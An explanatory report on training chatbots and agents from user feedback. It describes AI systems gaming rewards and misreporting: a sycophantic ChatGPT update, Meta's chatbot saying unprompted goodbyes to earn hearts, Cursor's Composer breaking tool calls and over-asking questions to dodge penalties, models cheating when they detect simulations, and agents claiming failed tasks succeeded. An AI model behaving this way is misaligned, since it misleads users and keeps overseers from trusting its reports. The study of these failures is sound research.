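Experiments help show which replies a satisfaction reward would favour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people received replies that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour in a personal conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where other people had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives.

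Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. In the experiment about real conflicts, approval also made them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A warmer or more neutral tone made no significant difference to these judgments. Participants often described the approving model as objective or honest, so they may not have realised that it was simply agreeing with them.

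People may also choose an agreeable chatbot after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

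Neither result shows that more flattery always earns better ratings. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and compared these with the model's normal behaviour without special instructions. In one experiment, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions.

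The accurate version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the normal version scored 4.41 and 4.26. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the normal one. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The accurate version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the normal version with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

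In another experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people used the models to improve emails, including a complaint to customer service about receiving the wrong headphones. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between the four versions. People may have rated the accurate version lower for its tone as well as for disagreeing, since the instructions affected both. The ratings also came from different conversations than the accuracy measurements, so the study doesn't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

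Obvious flattery can even lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), replies about personal and work conflicts ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings were higher for neutral or mildly supportive replies than for critical ones, but fell once replies became sycophantic.

These studies suggest that people penalise unwelcome disagreement more consistently than they reward extra praise. An agent trained on satisfaction might therefore never flatter customers enough for anyone to notice. The greater risk is that it will stop telling customers that a refund is outside the policy or that a booking has failed. Customers can recognise excessive flattery, but they often have no way to tell when the agent says something false about a system they can't see.

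Agents can also give way when customers argue. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to accept an opposing answer when a user gave it as a follow-up than when the models compared both answers side by side. They were also more likely to give way when the user gave detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning was wrong. So a model can accept a customer's mistaken reading of the refund policy in conversation, yet reject it when asked to compare it with the correct one. An accuracy check shouldn't treat a customer's insistence as evidence that the customer is right.

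### What real users' ratings reward

*Who's in Charge?* offers evidence from a much larger model in everyday use. The study used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions that conflicted with the user's values. Users gave these interactions a thumbs-up more often than average.

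Among conversations with signs that harm had already occurred, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval. Approval was far below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted sending a message the model had written. This fits the booking example, in which customers approve of a false claim until they discover the truth. The data can't prove that the harmful content caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

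The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour such replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The share of chosen replies that were harmful changed little when the reward model had more to choose from. A reward model with broader goals can therefore avoid amplifying users' preference for these replies, but this one did not reliably steer the agent away from them.

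## What happened when live products trained on user reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each published an account of training a live product on its users' reactions. Each company measured an improvement in how users responded, but its model also developed behaviors the company didn't want. Only Meta has published how heavily it weighted users' approval against other goals.

### Meta AI and the Love reaction

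Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts to train the chatbot. Users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages, most commonly in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. They often used hearts to end a conversation warmly.

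The team chose hearts over thumbs ratings after checking which new users were still active in their second week. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and someone who already enjoys the chatbot is likely both to leave hearts and to come back, so earning more hearts might not improve retention.

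Engineers then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used a million replies, each with the conversation that led up to it, chosen so that 10% had hearts. Given a random reply with a heart and a random reply without one, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true statements from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

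The reward model also gave low scores to proper refusals. If someone asks for dangerous instructions and the chatbot declines, that person is unlikely to leave a heart, so the refusal counts as 0, the same as a wrong or rude answer. The reward model then learns to score refusals low in general. The team tried to filter out such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them. A support agent that correctly refuses a refund would face the same problem.

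### Reading the weights as a choice

Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using three rewards. One reward model had learned to judge helpfulness from experts' comparisons of replies, another had learned to detect harmful replies, and the third predicted whether a user would react with a heart. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

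Adding the Love weight reduced the relative influence of helpfulness and safety, even though their own weights stayed the same. With a Love weight of 0.3, the weights add up to 1.3, so helpfulness has 54% of the total instead of 70%, and safety has 23% instead of 30%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the three reward models score on different scales. Someone at the company has to choose the weights, and so decide how much helpfulness and safety to risk for more hearts.

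Each reward model also had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and the software trained it on the one that scored highest. On prompts reserved for the Love reward model, a reply could therefore score highest by sounding affectionate, without needing a good helpfulness score.

Meta tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
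|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests in testing | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Meta's margin of error for this increase is 19% to 37%. For the smaller increase, it is under 1% to 19%, so the true gain could be close to nothing. Both margins are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, and one user can leave many hearts.

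The helpfulness score fell by about 16% at the highest Love weight. The scale has no natural zero, so the drop indicates that replies became less helpful, but not by how much. The safety changes are small, and Meta gives no margins of error for them. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot broke safety rules more often and wrongly refused fewer requests, as one would expect if it had become less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

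### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People left hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, and the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. The most heavily optimised chatbot began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. One user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell after each message.

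Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in this version. But the version with a Love weight of 0.1 said "bye" almost three times as often as the original, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The goodbyes became more frequent as the weight increased, and a reviewer who looked only for absurd conversations would have noticed the problem late.

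The extra goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the team noticed when reading the replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Reply length hardly changed.

Meta responded by trying several weights and favouring 0.1 over 0.3. Han and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, a stricter rule that counts a reply's Love score only if its helpfulness score is already high. An affectionate farewell in reply to "hello" would then earn nothing. A company with a support agent could apply the same idea by counting a customer's thanks only after confirming from the records that the agent completed the task.

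The team also proposes using the reward model to check new versions before release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave closely tracked the change in hearts from live users (a correlation of 0.95). But Meta hadn't trained those versions to raise that score. After such training, a high score can also mean that the chatbot has learned to write responses that the reward model overrates. Han and colleagues therefore recommend separate checks on helpfulness, facts and safety.

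### How OpenAI released a flattering ChatGPT

In spring 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of the model and gave a handful to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, OpenAI treated the share of users who came back as an important measure of success.

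| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the previous version, GG |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases HH to all users |
| April 25–27 | Users complain about flattery. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changes the system prompt to limit it |
| April 28 | OpenAI starts returning users to GG, which takes about a day |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of its mistake |

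The complaints were about responses such as ChatGPT telling a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI lists more serious effects, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse.

### Why the review didn't stop it

Most parts of OpenAI's review favoured the update. It generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

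The A/B test compared thumbs ratings, users' preferences between replies and how much people used ChatGPT. These measures were very close to the new reward, so the test couldn't reveal a problem caused by rewarding approval. If the model had learned to earn more thumbs-ups through flattery, the flattery would also have helped it win the test.

Some staff who tried the model before release said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than its public account suggests.

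Despite its testers' impressions, OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It has since called this "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

### What OpenAI thinks caused the flattery

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a more specific account on May 2, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse. Employees similarly told the Times that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

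Meta's weights show how this could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery, because adding a new reward reduces the share of every existing one even if their weights stay the same. But OpenAI has not published its own weights or compared HH with an otherwise identical version trained without thumbs ratings. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases. It is therefore unknown how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

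Returning to GG solved only part of the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have meant losing GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases, which involved conversations over many months.

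### What has changed at OpenAI since

Just after the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem had no easy fix and solving it fully would probably require changes to training. OpenAI made such a change for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as part of the reward. On an offline test, where lower is better, the main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

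These are OpenAI's own measurements. If the tests judged sycophancy the same way as the training reward, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what the scorer rewards. The live result is still encouraging because it comes from a random sample of real replies.

OpenAI also gave GPT-5's reasoning version tasks whose tools were disabled or returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. In a test with broken browsing tools, it gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3. An agent that claims a failed booking went through needs this kind of training, which a satisfaction reward alone doesn't provide.

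OpenAI kept learning from users. GPT-5 came with a router that chooses which model answers each question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on users' preferences, on when they switch models, and on measured correctness.

OpenAI still faced pressure to please users. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also began testing whether its models encourage emotional reliance.

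By August 2026 these tests were a routine part of ChatGPT updates, and one of them produced a new conflict between measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new model's messages followed the company's rules, down from 96.7% for the previous version. OpenAI released the model anyway, after live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live results more weight than a warning from another source. But this time the live experiments measured how often the model gave a bad reply, which is much better evidence of safety than whether users liked it. OpenAI said it would keep investigating the difference.

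The document has no separate section on sycophancy, but outside researchers have continued to measure it. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them, but 3.1% when instructed to put accuracy first. However, in conversations where the user deserved support, the instruction raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5%. In the study, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a test made of single questions would miss most of them.

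The effects of a bad reward can outlast its removal. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about them. That personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI says it withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before anyone found the cause. The reward was unrelated to users' ratings, but a company that finds a fault in a satisfaction reward could face the same delay.

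### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor makes a programming tool with its own coding agent, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a training process that could let Cursor release a new version of Composer every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from conversations with the current version, turns programmers' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of coding tests and releases it unless it does significantly worse than before.

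The speed helps keep the training data on-policy. Even so, the rewards are noisy, and Cursor needs very large batches to make progress.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, programmers kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The agent also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error. If the percentages are relative and users originally complained after 10% of messages, they would now complain after about 9.7%. That gain is small for one user but could be worthwhile across millions of edits.

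Kept edits are a better signal than hearts or thumbs because programmers can run the code before deciding whether to keep it. A kept edit can still contain a fault that appears later.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Sometimes it writes a call that the software can't carry out. Cursor originally left these broken calls out of training, which seems like a reasonable way to clean the data.

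Suppose a successful attempt scores +1, a failed one scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average. A broken tool call gets no score because the engineers discard it. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of what the model does. *The agent learns to dodge* (AI Beat, 2026) points out that the model needn't have planned this, though Jackson and colleagues describe Composer as deliberately breaking calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

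Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, making it worse than trying.

The second habit was asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. It was harder to recognise as a problem because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The reward never made asking a worse choice than editing. Without a change, the share of replies containing edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but they haven't published the new formula.

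If a company removes every conversation with a failed booking call from a support agent's training data, the agent may make more failed calls on difficult bookings. If only completed refunds can earn a bad rating, the agent may keep asking customers for details it already has instead of completing refunds. Engineers should therefore record which conversations they discard and track how often the agent acts, asks a question or hands over to a human.

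Cursor later made its feedback more precise. For Composer 2.5, engineers added a short hint at the point where the model had made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist. According to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, the model was then trained to match the improved predictions it made at that point after reading the hint. JD.com's shopping agent learned from customers' corrections in a similar way.

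### Do real users make tricks harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to do and will object. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and that each trick discovered serves as a bug report.

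There is evidence that simulations have their own weaknesses. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that Composer 2.5 found new ways to cheat on artificial training tasks, including tasks where it had to rebuild features that a model had removed from a program. Training on live use avoids the difference between simulated and real conditions.

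But neither trick that Composer learned in live use supports the claim very well. Broken tool calls may have annoyed programmers, but Cursor was throwing that evidence away. Users' reactions to the clarifying questions didn't correct the reward, and staff had to notice that edits were declining.

Meta's case is stronger evidence against the claim. Live users gave the chatbot 28% more hearts while it was learning to say goodbye for no reason. Users who disliked the sudden goodbyes could withhold a heart, but 99.9% of messages received none, so this irritation barely showed in the data. Researchers found the problem by reading conversations and counting words.

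ChatGPT's users did object, mostly by complaining in public, and within three days OpenAI had begun to act. Users in the earlier A/B test, however, had preferred the flattering version. GG had been in use for about a month by then without drawing comparable complaints, although Altman's remark suggests that this milder version was also too flattering.

Real users can therefore limit a trick when they notice it, the company records their response, and that response lowers the reward. Coding often meets the first condition, because a programmer can see that an edit is wrong and undo it. A customer with a false booking confirmation can't see the failure until much later, so Cursor's argument is weakest for support agents, where users' checks matter most. Frequent updates also leave little time to respond. If staff take two days to understand a complaint, a loop that updates every five hours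 could release nine more versions in the meantime.

Cursor expects its feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs. Programmers now usually respond within an hour of an edit, but they may soon leave an agent working for several hours and come back to a finished result. Cursor would then have fewer reactions to learn from, but each would concern a whole piece of work that the programmer can test.

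## How errors build up over repeated updates

In a learning loop, each version of the agent produces the conversations that train the next, so a labelling error can recur instead of affecting the model only once, as it would in a single training run. If a failed refund is labelled a success, the next version becomes slightly more likely to fail refunds in that way. Its failures then enter the next batch of conversations, where they can be mislabelled again.

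### What decides whether a loop improves

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and fails 200 of them. A program reads customers' reactions and chooses which conversations to train on. It accepts half of the failures, because the agent sounded confident and customers thanked it. It accepts only three-eighths of the successes, because many satisfied customers leave without replying. The training data then contains 100 failures and 300 successes, so the share of failures is 25%, up from 20%. If each new version's failure rate matches the share of failures in its training data, the rate rises from 20% to 25%, 31%, 37% and 44% over four updates. If the two acceptance rates were swapped, the failure rate would instead fall to 7% over the same four updates.

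Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J for the difference between these rates: the share of good answers that earn a reward minus the share of bad answers that do. In the refund example, J is 0.375 − 0.5, or −0.125. For GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at one request, they work out how p, the share of bad answers, changes during training:

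rate of change of p = −η × (J / s) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so bad answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. The product of the last two factors is about 0.0001 when 1% of answers are bad and 0.06 when half are. A rare error therefore spreads slowly at first and much faster once it is common. The researchers also trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicts.

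The formula assumes that errors in the reward are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. Wrong approvals that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, and can stop or reverse its progress even if they are rare at the start. A support agent could cause this kind of error if it discovers a phrase that customers always thank it for.

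An average can also hide a problem with one kind of request. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that lenient programming tests did not make errors more common, as long as the tests accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones. But in one run, close to half of the reward the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could identify in advance.

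### Nightly updates in a simulated shop

Kongsilp followed small agents through 127 simulated deployments, some lasting a year. Each day, an agent attempted 30 tasks and a judge chose which attempts the agent should learn from. Each night, fine-tuning on the chosen attempts updated a small adapter and left the rest of the model unchanged. Training also replayed the 150 most recent examples.

Most runs used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and an online shop with simulated customers. A regular test of 50 new shopping requests scored each purchase from 0 to 100 by how well it matched the request. The agents started at about 13, mainly because they usually ran out of steps before buying anything. Three of the judges were versions of a "reader", a separate model that saw the customer's request and reaction but not what the agent had done:

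| Judge | Simulated customers | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain-spoken | 63.2 |
| Customer's verdict, read without error | Plain-spoken | 41.6 |
| The agent itself | Plain-spoken | 27.0 |
| The agent itself, given the customer's words | Plain-spoken | 23.1 |
| None (no training) | Plain-spoken | 14.2 |
| Early reader | Plain-spoken | 39.7 |
| Lenient reader | Often polite or vague | 22.5 |
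| Strict reader | Often polite or vague | 45.1 |

When feedback was based on the true outcome, agents' scores reached about 62 within a week and stayed there, and one such agent still scored 61 after a year. These agents mostly learned to finish purchases rather than choose better products. During training, the share of test tasks that ended in a purchase rose from 19% to 99%, while the average score per purchase fell from 67 to 63. A score near zero therefore means that an agent had stopped buying.

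### Agents that judge their own work

Agents that judged their own attempts averaged 55 on day 7, almost as high as agents given the true outcome, and then lost most of the gain. Five agents that also used the customer's words to judge themselves ran for a year and declined too. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and finished at an average of 5, with three at zero. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including two that froze earlier learning, and all declined within two weeks.

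Between 17% and 47% of the lessons these agents accepted were failures, which may explain the decline. But these agents also retried failed tasks and trained on pairs of better and worse attempts, which the agents given the true outcome did not do, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from that extra training.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) reports similar declines in programming. The researchers trained four code models for five rounds on programs the models had written themselves. Some versions learned from every program, some from programs that passed a fixed check, and some from programs that the model itself had rated highly. Every version ended below its starting score on both main tests. In the clearest case of self-judging, the model's ratings of its programs rose while the programs' correctness fell.

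A fixed check, such as whether a program compiles, was not enough to prevent the decline either. Qwen2.5-Coder, one of the four models, initially solved 37.2% of the problems in one test. After five rounds it solved 4.3% with no filter, 9.8% when it trained only on programs that compiled, and 12.2% when it chose its own examples. With the compile check, 89.8% of the chosen programs ran, compared with 33.4% without a filter, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. In customer support, checking that the agent filled in the refund form properly would have the same weakness.

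Song and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that stable training needs outside checks, because three of the four models did better on that test with self-judging than with the fixed checks. The models also trained only on their own output, which is harsher than a support loop with new customer conversations every day. Still, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several other self-training studies in which gains stalled or reversed after many rounds.

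### When thanks means giving up

Using a separate reader keeps the agent from grading itself, because nightly training can't change the reader. But the reader can still misjudge customers' reactions. In one of Kongsilp's runs, a customer asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The customer replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The lenient reader gave this reaction its top score, so the agent was trained on a failed purchase as if it had succeeded.

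Three of the five agents with the lenient reader trained on one to three such reactions on the first night. Their scores fell to 3 or less the next day and never recovered. The other two agents reached 55 and 57 by day 14. Waiting for at least five lessons before training, and giving each lesson equal weight however many steps it had, reduced ruined runs from three in five to two in five.

The strict reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It abstains if the customer is only thanking the agent for its effort, hedging or moving on. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the lenient reader. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%.

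Four of the five agents with the strict reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single reply in which it politely gave up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for agents with the true outcome. Having too few lessons may have caused the decline, but agents with the early reader had even fewer and most kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp did not test an agent that learned from the true outcome at the slower rate.

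Across 97 shop runs, agents that had learned from a larger share of failures scored much lower on day 14 (a correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has stopped buying can produce only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since every agent started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 agents with a reader learned from a failure that night, and six of them scored 3 or less on day 14. Of the other 13, only one scored below 28, and it had never received a lesson.

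### What customers can't check

The shop's customers always knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp then used the strict reader in a customer service test, where agents change bookings, orders and phone plans in a database. The language model Gemini 3 Flash played a customer who could see the conversation but not the database. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked the agent even though it hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly classified the thanks as sincere.

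Only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded. The agents practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with telecom tasks appearing only in the tests:

| Model size and judge | Airline tasks completed | Retail | Telecom | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, strict reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
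| 0.6 billion, strict reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 21% → 15% |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 21% → 13% |

Before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For airline conversations, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. J was therefore 0.44 for retail and −0.24 for airline, so training on these airline reactions would teach the agent to fail. Some airline tasks required the agent to refuse a request, which may partly explain why customers were happier with failures. These rates come from only 34 accepted conversations, and retail performance didn't improve as its positive J would suggest.

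Each row of the table comes from three runs, and changes of less than about ten points could be noise. The larger model's collapse on airline tasks is much bigger than that. Across all tasks, the difference between its two judges on day 30 was not statistically significant.

These experiments used tiny models and simulated customers. Kongsilp designed the shop's customers and built the strict reader after seeing the lenient one fail. The strict reader's written guide included a reaction almost identical to the one about the loafers, so its results in the shop probably look better than they would with unfamiliar customers. A larger model might judge itself more accurately or learn more slowly from a few bad examples, but even a perfect reader of reactions can't recover information that the customer never had.

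A company should therefore sort its feedback by what the customer could check at the time:

| What the agent tells the customer | When the customer can check | What to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| "This should fix your login" | Within minutes | The customer's report after trying it |
| "I've moved you to an aisle seat" | On opening the booking | The booking record |
| "Your refund is on its way" | Days later | The payment record, or a later survey |
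| "The policy doesn't allow a refund" | Only by finding and understanding the policy | A review by someone who knows the policy |

Kongsilp also suggests learning from later returns and cancellations, because people don't return things out of politeness.

### Forgetting and narrowing

Correct lessons can also make an agent worse at other tasks. In the customer service test, about three-quarters of the lessons from true outcomes concerned airlines, even though retail had more than twice as many practice tasks, because the small models succeeded most often on airline tasks. Telecom scores fell in all six of these runs, by more than ten points in four of them. Kongsilp suggests that learning only from successes may make an agent specialize in what it already does well. The same could happen to a support agent if its company can easily confirm refunds but rarely learns whether troubleshooting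 advice worked.

The decline can be hard to notice. According to *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a growing number of studies find that a model's other abilities get worse while its score on the trained task is still rising. Rewriting the prompt instead of changing the weights doesn't remove the risk. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, methods that did this adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks.

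Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning on a model's own answers with fine-tuning on answers from other sources. When both methods reached similar scores on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier skills. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, caused less forgetting.

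*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that such comparisons exaggerate the difference because their fine-tuning settings were too aggressive. The researchers trained a model to use software tools at different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update). Gentler settings lowered the tool-use score by one percentage point but preserved nine points more of the model's earlier abilities. In another test, a model learned chemistry and then tool use. With aggressive settings, it scored well on tool use but forgot most of its chemistry, while with gentler settings it kept both.

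Even with gentle settings, ordinary fine-tuning on legal exam questions lowered the model's scores on earlier skills by 9.9 points, compared with 5.4 for an on-policy method. On-policy training therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but a company using either method should test old skills as well as new ones when choosing its settings.

How the company measures those old skills also matters. Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, a solution to a maths problem or a refusal of a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice questions changed much less. A support company that tests its agent with a multiple-choice policy quiz could miss a decline in how the agent handles real conversations.

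Replay, which protected earlier skills at Airbnb, helps if the examples are good. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the latest version of the model answered old requests, and training reused only the answers that passed a check. This reduced forgetting, but replaying low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the original examples.

### Losing safe behaviour

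Repeated updates can also weaken a model's refusals and other safeguards. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming. Its safety score, which combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Its average score on the three new subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7, and its general knowledge score fell only slightly, from 46.1 to 44.8. A company that tested only knowledge and the new tasks would have considered the training a success and missed the drop in safety.

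When the researchers made safety examples 10% of the training data, the final safety score was 64.8, compared with 85.2 for their own method. Their method steers updates away from the weight changes that most affect safe behaviour, then tests the model on 200 harmful requests after each subject. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, the method adds a short round of training on safety examples. Comparing every version with the original stops small losses from adding up unnoticed.

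Current models may hold up better than Llama-2, which dates from 2023. But the training data in this experiment was ordinary, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also warns that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken safeguards. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on self-generated tasks gradually became less safe. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. By contrast, their service agent with memory changed suddenly after one well-rated refund.

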